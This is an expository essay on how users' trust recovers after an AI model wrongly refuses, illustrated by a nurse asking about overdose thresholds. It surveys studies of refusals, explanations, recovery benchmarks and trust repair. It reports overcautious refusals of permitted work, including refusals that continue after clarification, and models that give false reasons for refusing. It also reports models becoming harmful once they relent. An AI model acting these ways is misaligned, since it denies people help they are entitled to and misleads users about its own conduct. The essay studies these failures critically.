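Nahar and colleagues tested whether a reason makes a refusal more acceptable. Each of their 599 participants rated 18 replies to general questions on subjects such as health, law and physics. One group saw only answers, half of them false. The other four groups also saw refusals, either two or four among the 18, with or without a reason. The unexplained refusal was "I'm unable to answer that question", or nearly the same words. The explained version added that the AI hadn't found enough relevant information or had found conflicting information.

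The table shows average satisfaction with the refusals on a five-point scale.

| Refusals among the 18 replies | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal clearly helped when refusals were rare, but the smaller rise when they were frequent could be due to chance. People who received four explained refusals also saw each of the two reasons twice. They may have tired of the refusals or noticed that the reasons were stock phrases. The experiment can't separate these possibilities.

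The explanation made a refusal easier to accept, but even 1.91 is a poor score, since 1 meant "not at all satisfied". Answers scored almost two points higher than refusals on average, and all four groups were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. People who received two explained refusals were slightly less satisfied across all 18 replies than people who received none (3.21 against 3.38).

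The results for trust are harder to interpret because the refusals did no measurable damage overall for an explanation to repair. After the 18 replies, participants rated the whole system on 13 items, including how trustworthy, competent and likable it was, and the five groups gave similar overall ratings. But participants who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did, and explanations didn't reduce the gap. These participants were also worse than others at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

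Nahar and colleagues found no sign that an assistant's willingness to say "I don't know" makes the answers it does give more believable. Participants judged the answers equally accurate whether the system never, rarely or often refused.

These refusals were about missing knowledge, so they didn't involve accusing anyone or enforcing a rule. Users seem to tolerate that kind better than ethical refusals, judging by Pasch's comparisons. A reason such as "I thought you might harm yourself" could easily lower satisfaction. The participants also hadn't chosen the questions and didn't need the answers.

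The reasons were also untrue in a sense. Nahar and colleagues had a correct answer to every question and rotated which questions the system refused, so one participant read that the AI lacked information on a question it had answered for another. These reasons raised satisfaction with rare refusals by more than half a point, even though they were unrelated to why the refusals occurred.

### A robot's reason for not coming

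The firefighting experiment by Webb and colleagues is better suited to studying recovery because players rated their trust in the robot repeatedly, on a scale from 1 to 10. Halfway through the game, the robot declined to come. Nineteen players read only "I'm busy." The other 19 read that it couldn't come yet because it had to help someone out of the building first. In both versions, the robot arrived 30 seconds later and cooperated for the rest of the game.

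| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Had to help someone evacuate | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Telling players that the robot had left for an emergency hardly reduced their initial loss of trust, but by the end they had almost regained their earlier trust. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a rejection and only later think about why it happened. The reason may also have changed how players understood the robot's later help. If they believed it had left for an emergency, its return showed that the emergency was over, whereas players who had read only "I'm busy" had less reason to think it would come next time.

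The effect may be smaller than it appears. Players also completed a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game, and their scores fell by 6.35 points when refusals came with no reason and by 5.79 when they came with one. Webb and colleagues count this in favour of explanations because only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are almost the same. "I'm busy" is also curt, so politeness may explain some of the difference in the repeated ratings.

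The larger difficulty is that the robot's refusal was justified, and its explanation gave players reason to think so. An honest explanation of a wrongful refusal has to admit that the assistant should have helped. The nurse may appreciate the honesty, but she won't conclude that the assistant was right to refuse, as the players could about the robot. The robot also did nothing more to disappoint its players, whereas an assistant with an unchanged filter may refuse the nurse again the next night.

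### Explanations that raise trust too far

Players couldn't see the person the robot was helping, so a robot that was helping no one could have sent the same message. Explanations can raise trust whether or not the machine deserves it, and researchers found evidence of this long before language models. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had students use an automated aid to decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had learned why the aid might err. Knowing this increased their trust and reliance, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

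The explanation made students more willing to use a good aid they would otherwise have rejected, but it also made students more willing to use an aid that didn't deserve their trust.

A likely reason is that knowing why a mistake happens doesn't tell a user how often it happens. Suppose one assistant wrongly refuses one in 50 of the nurse's overdose questions and another refuses half of them. Both could truthfully tell her, "I sometimes mistake clinical questions for signs of self-harm." This explanation makes each refusal understandable, so she may trust both assistants more, although only the first deserves it. She also needs a rough idea of how often the mistake happens, or a way to recognise the questions that cause it.

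More recent work with language models also suggests that an explanation's content matters. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high school graduates science and mathematics problems that they were unlikely to be able to solve, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer, some also saw an argument for it, and some saw arguments for and against it. The rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

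| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, although in their data acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. Two-sided explanations were the better safeguard because people who saw them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. Each group had only 25 people, so the smaller differences may be noise.

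An assistant could likewise give reasons for and against a refusal: "People at risk sometimes ask this, but so do nurses, and I can't tell which you are." A nurse would then have grounds to contest the decision as well as to accept it. We can only guess whether this would help refused users, because Palod and colleagues studied answers, not refusals, and nobody in their experiment had a personal stake in the problem.

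### Explanations with no information

Researchers call an explanation placebic when it has the form of a reason but adds no information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues. A researcher asked people at a library's copying machine to let her go first. When she had only five pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she gave the placebic reason that she had to make copies.

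Eiband and colleagues looked for the same effect in a mock nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants got no explanations, ten got real ones and ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The groups with real and empty explanations reported similar trust, generally higher than the group with none. Four people in each of those two groups chose the salad and nobody in the group without explanations did, but with ten people per group, chance could explain that difference.

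A larger experiment found less evidence that empty explanations please people. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim a US state pension, then tested them without help. After each practice case, one group received useful feedback, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another group read only that the correct age would pay the most, and a third received no explanation.

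In the test, people missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. People did clearly better with useful explanations than with empty ones, but both groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent. Empty explanations did not make people more satisfied with the practice than no explanation did.

"I can't help with that because it goes against my safety guidelines" explains almost nothing, since the nurse could already guess that the assistant refuses things its guidelines forbid. She may notice how little it explains more readily than the people at the copying machine did. Langer and her colleagues proposed that people examine a reason closely only when something prompts them to, and a patient in danger would surely prompt the nurse. Someone asking an idle question might accept the explanation.

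An explanation may affect users even if they don't read it. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people who only believed they could look up how an algorithm works felt they understood it better, which can lead them to rely on it without good reason. A refusal that links to the company's usage policy might therefore reassure users who never open the link.

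### Blaming an outside cause

An assistant can also explain a refusal by blaming something beyond its control. In a 2024 experiment by Bai and Chen, which Webb and colleagues summarise, a robot departed from a person's instructions during a navigation task. It then blamed its own integrity, its own ability or an outside cause, or gave no explanation. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed an outside cause and least when it admitted a failure of integrity.

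People have a sensible reason to respond this way. If a fallen tree blocks a delivery, the delay is weak evidence about the driver. But this reasoning depends on the explanation being true, and a provider that wants its customers back has an incentive to blame outside causes. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, tax accountants who blamed office politics for an accusation of dishonesty also kept more support than those who apologised, until an investigation found them guilty.

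A safety filter makes it unusually easy for an assistant to blame a mistaken refusal on an outside cause. If a filter blocked the nurse's question, the assistant can truthfully write that something other than the model stopped the reply. But the company controls the filter, and to the nurse, the assistant and the filter are parts of one product. Telling her "a separate system blocked this" could leave her thinking that nobody she deals with is responsible. A fairer explanation would name the filter's owner: "Our company's safety filter stopped my reply, and it may have been wrong."

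A false outside cause also misleads the user about what to do next. If the assistant blames a temporary fault, the nurse may wait and try again when she should be checking the handbook. She is unlikely to catch the lie in time. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that false explanations are more persuasive than honest ones.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

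Even if a company decides not to lie about its filters, its model may give a false reason for a refusal without anyone intending it. After writing "I can't help with that," the model may produce whatever reason usually follows that sentence. Kim and Kim's training experiment makes this plausible, because learning the stock refusal sentence made a model refuse many more harmless questions.

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison et al., 2026) found a gap between what models write about a request and what they do with it. The study asked 18 versions of various models for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models refused 75.4% of the requests, even when helping posed no separate safety risk. In 57.5% of cases, they engaged with the reason the rule shouldn't apply, but this did not lead them to help. The paper concludes that the models' refusals are decoupled from their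 ability to reason about whether a rule is legitimate. However, a model might see the flaw in a rule and have another ground for refusing, so the result doesn't prove that the reasons it gives are false.

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they reply, provide some evidence in the other direction. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open models and found that the written reasoning influences the decision to refuse. When they held a piece of reasoning fixed, the model became much more consistent in whether it refused. The reasoning is therefore part of the cause, although it could still leave out something important. Users of the leading commercial models usually can't see the full reasoning, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries, as Palod and colleagues point out.

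Models can often predict whether they will refuse a request. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, worded in several ways, and then made the same requests in fresh conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%.

Their predictions were much worse for borderline requests, which a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Accuracy there ranged from 56% to 79%. Under Gondil's definition of borderline, a model that always predicted its more common response would have been right 60% to 80% of the time on each of these requests. The models' confidence ratings also differed in reliability. Across all the requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 98.3% of the time when it gave its highest confidence rating, and Llama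 only 76.3%. GPT-5.2 was overconfident and gave its highest rating to 80% of its wrong predictions.

Wrongful refusals are probably common among borderline requests like the nurse's. When the assistant tells her, "If you say this is about a patient, I can help", it is predicting its own behaviour in the kind of case where Gondil found such predictions least reliable. It may refuse again after she confirms this, which would be worse than making no offer. If she has already supplied the detail, the assistant can avoid this problem by answering in the same message.

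However, predicting a refusal is easier than explaining one. A person may know that she always sneezes in a certain room without knowing whether the cause is dust or the cat. None of these experiments compared the reason a model gave for a wrongful refusal with the actual cause, so it is unknown how often the two match.

When a filter is responsible, the company can close much of this gap. The technical codes Jordan used already separate a filter's blocks from a model's refusals, and a company could tell users this in plain words. When the model itself refused, the safest explanation mentions only what both sides can see in the conversation. For example, "Your question didn't say who had taken the tablets" is true whatever happened inside the model, and the nurse can confirm it by scrolling up, whereas she has no way to check "I was worried about you," which may be untrue.

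## Reversing the refusal and giving the help

Even after an honest explanation, the nurse doesn't have the figure she asked for. To provide it, the assistant has to consider her clarification, reassess the request and then answer it. It can go wrong at each step, by treating "I'm a nurse" as a trick, by believing her but still offering only general advice, or by becoming so accommodating that it stops judging her later requests.

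### How well models recover

*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this ability called CarryOnBench. It starts from 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a celebrity on Instagram and later explains that she is taking a class in social media marketing. After the model's first reply, a simulated user follows a planned series of moves, such as explaining the purpose or complaining, and Gemini 3 Flash writes each message to fit the conversation so far. Each of the 14 models tested had 5,970 of these conversations and gave two to six replies in each.

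To measure how useful the replies were, the researchers had five models answer each request with its harmless purpose in mind. Other models then split those answers into separate pieces of information, merged the duplicates and removed anything that could help someone do harm. This left a checklist of about 18 items per request. A conversation's utility is the percentage of those items that the model being tested covered in at least one reply. GPT-5.2 also scored each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as harmful, and each conversation took the score of its most harmful reply.

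The test has four conditions. In the first, the model receives only the harmful-looking request. In the second, called the oracle, it receives the request and the harmless purpose in one message. In the third, the user reveals the purpose in at least one follow-up message. In the fourth, the user's follow-ups only complain, reword the request or fill time ("Hmm"). The table shows utility in each condition. It also shows the share of conversations judged harmful, first based on the opening reply alone and then on the whole conversation with clarification.

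| Model | First reply | Purpose stated at the start | Purpose clarified later | No clarification | Harmful, first reply | Harmful, after clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 45.9 | 49.9 | 28.5 | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.7 | 48.8 | 51.3 | 31.1 | 9.3% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 63.2 | 65.4 | 42.8 | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 37.6 | 72.1 | 74.8 | 48.6 | 7.8% | 27.0% |
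| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5 | 25.2 | 52.5 | 15.3 | 5.6% | 28.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.2 | 35.7 | 37.0 | 17.8 | 13.9% | 31.1% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23.5 | 56.8 | 64.4 | 33.7 | 4.5% | 37.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 23.3 | 48.8 | 61.3 | 34.2 | 8.4% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 | 52.1 | 57.4 | 31.4 | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.3 | 56.8 | 71.2 | 40.2 | 7.8% | 54.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.0 | 40.0 | 45.1 | 27.8 | 39.4% | 63.2% |
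| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | 70.7 | 75.2 | 49.6 | 9.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 29.6 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 44.1 | 24.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.0 | 61.2 | 73.8 | 48.2 | 27.4% | 67.2% |

Every model gave much more useful information when it knew the purpose from the start, so the poor first replies did not come from ignorance. To express how much a model recovers, Zheng and colleagues use this formula:

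recovery = (utility after clarification − utility of the first reply) ÷ utility with the purpose stated at the start

For Claude Haiku 4.5, that gives (49.9 − 20.2) ÷ 45.9, or about 65%. Haiku ended up covering more of the checklist than when it knew the purpose from the start, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of the help was still missing. If Haiku had only matched its oracle result of 45.9, it would have scored 56%. A more helpful first reply also lowers the score. GPT-5 mini scores 52% and DeepSeek V3.1 scores 54%, although GPT-5 mini exceeded its oracle result and DeepSeek was the only model that fell short.

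Thirteen of the 14 models beat the oracle, but they had the advantage of two to six replies in which to cover the checklist instead of one. Comparing conversations with and without clarification is fairer because they were equally long. Clarification raised scores by 17 to 37 points, depending on the model.

### What the user says

Some follow-up messages worked much better than others. The researchers compared the useful content of each reply with the same model's average. Replies scored 16.4 points above average when the user had just stated a purpose, and 14.9 points above when she had asked again with the purpose built into the question. They scored 7.1 points below average when she had pushed back without adding anything new. Stating a purpose was also safer than asking again, raising the harm score by 0.32 points instead of 0.84.

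Scores were lowest after messages such as "I see, okay", at 16.1 points below average. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models become more cautious when users disengage. A simpler explanation is that users who send such messages aren't asking for anything.

The nurse will therefore probably get further by saying "It's for a patient on my ward" than by asking "Why won't you help me?" The models were right not to reward the complaint, because it is no evidence of her purpose. But a person who has just been misjudged may well complain first, and Zeng, Hasan and He found more hostile messages after refusals. If the assistant asks "Who has taken the tablets?", she doesn't have to work out which kind of message will get its help.

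### Unsafe and redundant recovery

A model's judgment can get worse as it becomes useful again, which the researchers call unsafe recovery. Qwen3-Next-80B gave the most useful information after clarification, but its share of harmful conversations rose from 9.4% to 65.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5's share rose only from 7.9% to 12.2%, but it gave considerably less useful information.

Part of the rise comes from the measurement, because the first percentage is based on one reply and the second on the worst of several. If each of Qwen3-Next's replies had an independent 9.4% chance of being harmful, about a third of its conversations would have contained a harmful one. The actual share was twice that, so its replies do seem to have become more likely to be harmful. Haiku's small rise could come entirely from the extra replies.

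Qwen3-Next's average harm score rose from 1.5 for the first reply to 3.9 over conversations with clarification, but it also reached 3.3 when users clarified nothing, so much of the increase seems to have come from continuing the conversation rather than from the clarification. The scoring may also be too strict. The judge's instructions include the request and the reply but not the user's real purpose, so some of the replies scored as harmful may have suited the person who asked. That strictness is defensible, since a malicious user could tell the same story about a marketing class.

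A firm initial refusal gave no lasting protection. With clarification, average harm scores ended between 3.0 and 3.3 whether the first reply had covered none of the checklist, a little of it or most of what the model could offer. A company that checks only the initial refusal could easily think its assistant is safer than it is.

In redundant recovery, the model keeps replying at length but mostly repeats itself. The nurse might explain herself twice and read three times that an overdose can need urgent treatment before symptoms appear. In conversations with clarification, the share of covered items that the model had covered before rose from 36% by the fourth message to 77% by the twelfth. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of repetition. But repetition is bound to increase as the checklist fills up, and GPT-5 mini had less left to add because its first reply had covered more than any other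 model's.

CarryOnBench tests whether a model can give the help, but it doesn't measure trust. Its simulated users always had a harmless purpose and never gave up or switched to a rival product, as a real nurse might after another unhelpful reply. Human raters found 82% of the users' messages natural. The model that marked the checklists agreed with two human checkers 72% and 79% of the time, about as often as the checkers agreed with each other. Developers have since released successors to many of the tested models, so the benchmark's results are a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026.

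### Compensation, treatment and procedure

Complaint researchers have for decades studied how people feel about a reversal, though mostly with money at stake. Gelbrich and Roschk (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Organizational Complaint Handling and Customer Responses*, combined 87 studies with 28,826 participants. They sorted companies' responses into compensation, employees' behaviour, and procedures, such as how quickly and easily the company deals with a complaint. Each mainly affected one kind of fairness. Compensation made the result seem fairer (a standardised effect of .53), good treatment made the interaction seem fairer (.59), and good procedures made the process seem fairer (.51).

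The compensation category includes refunds, replacements and even apologies, so the .53 is not the effect of material redress alone. Of these, a replacement is closest to helping a user after a wrongful refusal, because the customer gets what they came for, only late.

The three kinds of fairness then had different effects on two kinds of satisfaction.

| Kind of fairness | Satisfaction with how the company handled the complaint | Overall satisfaction with the company |
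|---|---|---|
| Result | .54 | .31 |
| Treatment | .12 | .41 |
| Process | .11 | .19 |

The .12 and .11 are not statistically significant, and neither is the difference between .41 and .31. Overall satisfaction predicted loyalty better than satisfaction with how the complaint was handled (.56 against .30). On these figures, whether the nurse is happy with the correction would depend largely on getting the answer, but whether she keeps using the assistant would depend at least as much on how it treated her. How customers were treated mattered more when they had lost no money, as in a free chat, but that comparison rests on only 13 samples. Gelbrich and Roschk left trust out of their model because too few studies had measured it.

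Good treatment doesn't seem to replace the missing result. In the experiments in *How much is enough?* (Kenesei and Kolos, 2026), people expected about as much compensation from a warm employee as from a neutral one, although warmth improved the experience. They also expected more compensation after outcome failures than after process failures, and more when the failure was severe. A kind message without the figure would still leave the nurse with an outcome failure, possibly a severe one.

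*Is Trust for Sale?* (Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel, 2015) measured trust itself. The 127 participants imagined that one person had cost another $100, through either lack of skill or dishonesty, and had then paid back nothing, $100 or $150. They rated their trust in the person who caused the loss on a seven-point scale.

| Compensation | Trust after a failure of competence | Trust after a failure of integrity |
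|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 1.37 |
| $100 | 5.03 | 1.93 |
| $150 | 5.42 | 1.84 |

Full repayment raised trust by about two points when the cause was lack of skill. The extra $50 made no significant difference, and no amount of money raised trust significantly when the cause was dishonesty. A second experiment found the same pattern when 137 students chose whom to work with next. Nobody rated their trust before the loss, so it is unclear whether 5.03 is a full recovery. The participants were also onlookers who had lost nothing.

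If this carries over to refusals, giving the answer should restore much of a nurse's trust if she thinks the assistant misread her, but much less if she blames the company's priorities, since one late answer doesn't change those.

### Giving too much

The evidence gives companies little reason to add extras to the right answer, such as a free month's subscription or several pages of unrequested toxicology. Service researchers call this over-compensation. In *More Money, More Trust?* (2014), a laboratory experiment with 115 people by the same three researchers, those who received more than they had lost trusted the other person less than those who received exactly what they had lost. Onlookers' trust was about the same either way, which suggests that experiments with onlookers may miss some of the harm. *How much compensation is too much?* found that paying back more than 150% of the price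 did not further increase loyalty in any group of customers.

The wider literature is less settled. Kenesei and Kolos describe earlier research in which extra cash made hotel guests more satisfied after overbooking but no more likely to plan a return. An assistant's attempt to repair trust would also achieve little if it raised users' ratings but left their reliance on the assistant unchanged.

An assistant can also over-compensate in a way a hotel cannot, by relaxing its caution. After wrongly suspecting the nurse, it might answer everything else she asks that night without considering the risks. CarryOnBench does not show that unsafe recovery comes from an attempt to make amends, but the result looks the same, because the user gets risky help beyond what her purpose requires.

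### Letting the user shape the answer

When an assistant reverses a refusal after a benign clarification, the user has contributed to the recovery by supplying the information that changed the decision. Service researchers call this customer participation. In *Customer Participation in Service Recovery*, Van Vaerenbergh, Hazée and Costers combined 21 studies with 7,872 customers and found that participation correlated only weakly (.20 to .28) with perceived fairness, satisfaction and intentions to return or recommend the company. Compensation and good treatment have markedly larger effects.

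Participation helped more when customers could choose the outcome than when they could only take part in the process. It helped less when the company also offered compensation or an apology, and probably less online, although the paper's abstract states the opposite of both findings. Answering an assistant's questions is participation in the process, the less effective kind, and the nurse may see it as extra work that the assistant caused. Asking whether she wants the threshold alone or help applying it to her patient would give her a say in the outcome, but with a patient waiting, the assistant should give the threshold before asking even that.

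### Refusals the model cannot undo

All of this assumes that the model itself refused. If a company's filter stopped the exchange, the model may be unable to help even when it would otherwise do so. The nurse's clarification may trigger the filter again, since it will probably mention the overdose.

The company should at least tell her that a filter stopped the reply. A useful notice would also tell her whether explaining herself could make any difference. If it couldn't, the assistant shouldn't invite her to explain, because she would spend a minute describing her patient, get blocked again and suffer a double deviation. The notice should also point her to somewhere she can get the figure now, such as a poisons information service. The company has to build this notice into the product, because a filter may cut the model off before it can write one.

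A company can pass a blocked request to an older model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, so that the user gets an answer without anyone overruling the filter. If the older model's answer is worse, though, the user needs to know which model wrote it.

An appeal asks the company to reconsider its decision. Social media companies have more experience with appeals than AI developers. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to let users complain when their posts are removed, and forbids platforms from deciding those complaints by automated means alone. Legislators had users' posts in mind, but the same procedure could work for answers that an assistant withholds.

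The right to appeal may not restore much trust by itself. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested several forms of appeal against automated moderation decisions. None made people see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal at all. In their appeals, people disputed the decision but also objected to automated moderation itself. The study is about users punished for their posts, and punishment may offend people more than a withheld answer does.

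Trust may also depend on whether the company reverses the refusal voluntarily. In *On the Psychology of Financial Compensations to Restore Fairness Transgressions*, Desmet, de Cremer and van Dijk (2010) found that larger payments increased trust only when the person at fault offered them freely. When a third party forced the payment, its size made no difference. A company that corrects its filter after noticing the mistake might therefore regain more trust than one that does so on a regulator's orders, even if users get the same answers. The experiment didn't cover appeals to the company's own staff, which fall somewhere between voluntary and forced correction.

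Appeals are still useful for finding mistakes, but to measure how often its blocks are wrongful, a company also has to review a random sample of the blocks that nobody appealed against. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 requests, users appeal against 50 of the blocks, and reviewers reverse 30. The company can't conclude that 60% of its blocks are wrongful, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, or that only 3% are, because most refused users probably just left.

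A human reviewer can consider things that a filter misses, but the review takes time and somebody has to read the conversation. A biologist on a months-long project can wait two days for a decision, but the nurse can't. She may also have described her patient in a chat that she didn't expect a stranger to read. Reviewers see only what she wrote, so they need a way to ask her for more information.

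For people like the biologist, it makes more sense to verify them in advance. Under verified access, the company checks who a user is and what she works on, then loosens the restrictions on her account. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes such a programme for vetted life science institutions, which would get detailed answers to sensitive questions but still no help with weapons. This avoids a weakness of asking users to clarify in chat, where anyone can claim to be a scientist. But it favours people at large institutions who have the paperwork to prove what they do, and a nurse at a small clinic may not know that she needs verification until she is refused.

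Verified access could also help users judge how much to trust the assistant. A biologist who knows what her account permits has less need to guess whether the next refusal is a mistake, as long as the company keeps its filters consistent with what it told her.

### A bad reversal and a good one

Suppose the model itself decided to refuse, and the nurse now writes that she is on a ward and a patient has taken the tablets. In a bad reversal, the assistant thanks her for the context, apologises twice, repeats that overdoses can be serious and asks whether she herself is safe. When she objects, it gives a single figure for an average adult without asking what the patient weighs or when he took the tablets. To make amends, it promises to answer her other questions tonight without asking why. The extra exchange has delayed her, the figure may not apply to her patient, and the assistant has offered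 to stop using its judgment.

In a good reversal, the help comes in the next message. The assistant writes that it should have asked who the question was about. It then gives the dose per kilogram of body weight at which a patient needs medical assessment, and asks for his weight and when he took the tablets so that it can help her apply that threshold. It adds that he may feel well at first, that the antidote works best when given early, and that she should call the poisons service now if she is in any doubt.

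The assistant still can't check that she is a nurse. But the dose at which someone needs assessment is less useful for planning an overdose than the lethal dose. And if she had made up the ward and taken the tablets herself, the advice to get treatment immediately would be what she most needed to read.

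## Repeated refusals and broken promises

Suppose the assistant reversed its refusal, gave the nurse the dose threshold, and apologized for not asking who had taken the tablets. A week later she asks about a patient who has swallowed too much ibuprofen, and the assistant gives her the crisis line again. The second refusal may delay her no longer than the first, but it changes her view of what caused both refusals and how much the apology meant.

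### Why a second refusal means more

After one refusal, she could blame chance or the wording of her question. A second makes a lasting cause more likely, such as a filter that blocks most questions about overdoses. Suppose that after the first refusal and its quick correction she put the probability of a lasting cause at 20%. With such a cause, the assistant would refuse 90% of her overdose questions, and without one it would refuse 10%. After the second refusal, Bayes' rule gives:

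probability of a lasting cause = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

She now puts the chance that the assistant will refuse her next overdose question at 65%, up from 26%. These numbers are invented, but it is reasonable for her to take the second refusal much more seriously than the first.

She may also decide that the apology was insincere, because "I should have asked" suggested that the assistant knew better, and a week later it didn't ask. The apology may have been accurate about the first conversation without affecting the second. Either way, it didn't predict improvement, so she has good reason to trust the next apology less.

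A new refusal in a later conversation, after the assistant has recovered from the first, is a repeated failure. If the user explains that the patient is on her ward and the assistant still refuses, the recovery itself has failed, which is called a double deviation.

### Research on double deviation

*Customer Satisfaction in Service Repair* (2024) traces the term "double deviation" to *The Service Encounter*, a 1990 paper by Bitner, Booms and Tetreault. To learn what separates very satisfactory encounters from very dissatisfactory ones, they collected 700 incidents from customers of airlines, hotels and restaurants and sorted them by what the employees had done. Their method captures what customers remember, so it is useful for finding kinds of failure but not for estimating how common each kind is.

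Most researchers have since studied only the first failure. Mirza and colleagues list one review that covers 43 studies of double deviation and another that covers 1,307 studies of service failure and recovery in general.

For *A Longitudinal Study of Complaining Customers' Evaluations of Multiple Service Failures and Recovery Efforts* (2002), James Maxham and Richard Netemeyer surveyed people who had complained to a company, several times over 20 months. A satisfactory recovery could produce the recovery paradox after one failure but not after two. Magnini's students reacted similarly to an imagined second failure, while these customers had experienced theirs. However, people who suffer two failures may differ from people who suffer one, for instance because they use the service more.

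There is less evidence on what helps once a recovery has failed. *The harmful consequences of failed recoveries in the banking industry* reports that explanations, apologies, perceived fairness, anger and the size of the original failure each affected customers' responses differently. In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), people worked online with a robot that repeatedly violated their trust, and compensation restored trust better than the other responses. For the nurse, compensation would again mean giving her the answer, so after a second refusal the assistant should give her the ibuprofen threshold or tell her where to get it before apologizing further.

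### Robots that keep making mistakes

Researchers can examine repeated failures more closely in experiments with robots, because they can decide when the robot makes a mistake. In *Having the Right Attitude* (2022), Esterwood and Robert had 100 people work with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot picked ten boxes, getting the third, sixth and ninth wrong, and the participant checked each serial number. It gave each participant the same kind of response after every error, except in one group, where it stayed silent.

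| Response | The robot's message |
|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time." |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong." |
| Explanation | "I see, that was the wrong serial number." |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box." |

None of the messages had a clear average effect on how far trust fell after any of the three errors. In the separate analyses of each error, the only significant result involving the messages was for promises after the second error. Those promises worked better for people who already liked the idea of working with robots, and were possibly the worst response for people who didn't. Each group had 20 people, so this result is suggestive at best.

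*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) summarises a larger experiment with the same warehouse. After three errors, none of the robot's responses had fully restored people's view of its ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well, and denials did worst. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023) reports 240 participants and quotes Robert as saying "three strikes and you're out". But the experiment doesn't establish a limit of three, because the researchers measured trustworthiness only once, at the end, and couldn't see whether the responses had worked after the first error and then stopped working.

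Trust repair strategies may never have worked very well. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports on Esterwood and Robert's later meta-analysis of 22 experiments, with 3,763 participants in total, that compared some response with no response. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Results vary across individual studies. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), a justification, a promise and even a denial all restored trust in a robot during a game.

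A refusal looks like a choice, unlike a wrong box, which is an honest mistake. *Trust Violations Due to Error or Choice* (2025) found that people's views of a partner's ability, goodwill and integrity all recovered when it explained an error, but only their view of its ability recovered when it explained a choice. It made no difference whether the partner was a robot or a person. If the nurse thinks the assistant chose to refuse her, her trust will probably recover less than the warehouse experiments suggest. In a review, Esterwood and Robert (2022) noted that researchers had not explicitly studied robots that violate a person's trust in their goodwill, for example by acting directly against what the person wants.

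### When a promise fails

A promise raises the user's expectations, so breaking it should damage trust more than saying nothing. Uber riders behaved roughly this way when a third late trip followed repeated apologies. The warehouse robot also broke its promises. After its first "I'll do better", it picked two right boxes and then another wrong one. But on average, trust fell about as far among people who heard the promises as among those whose robot stayed silent. The experiment therefore offers no evidence that a broken promise does extra damage for most people, although it was too small to rule this out.

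Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with people. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had participants decide over several rounds whether to entrust money to a partner who let them down. Trust recovered if the partner then behaved well for long enough, and a promise to change made it recover faster. If the partner had also deceived them, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and a run of good behaviour.

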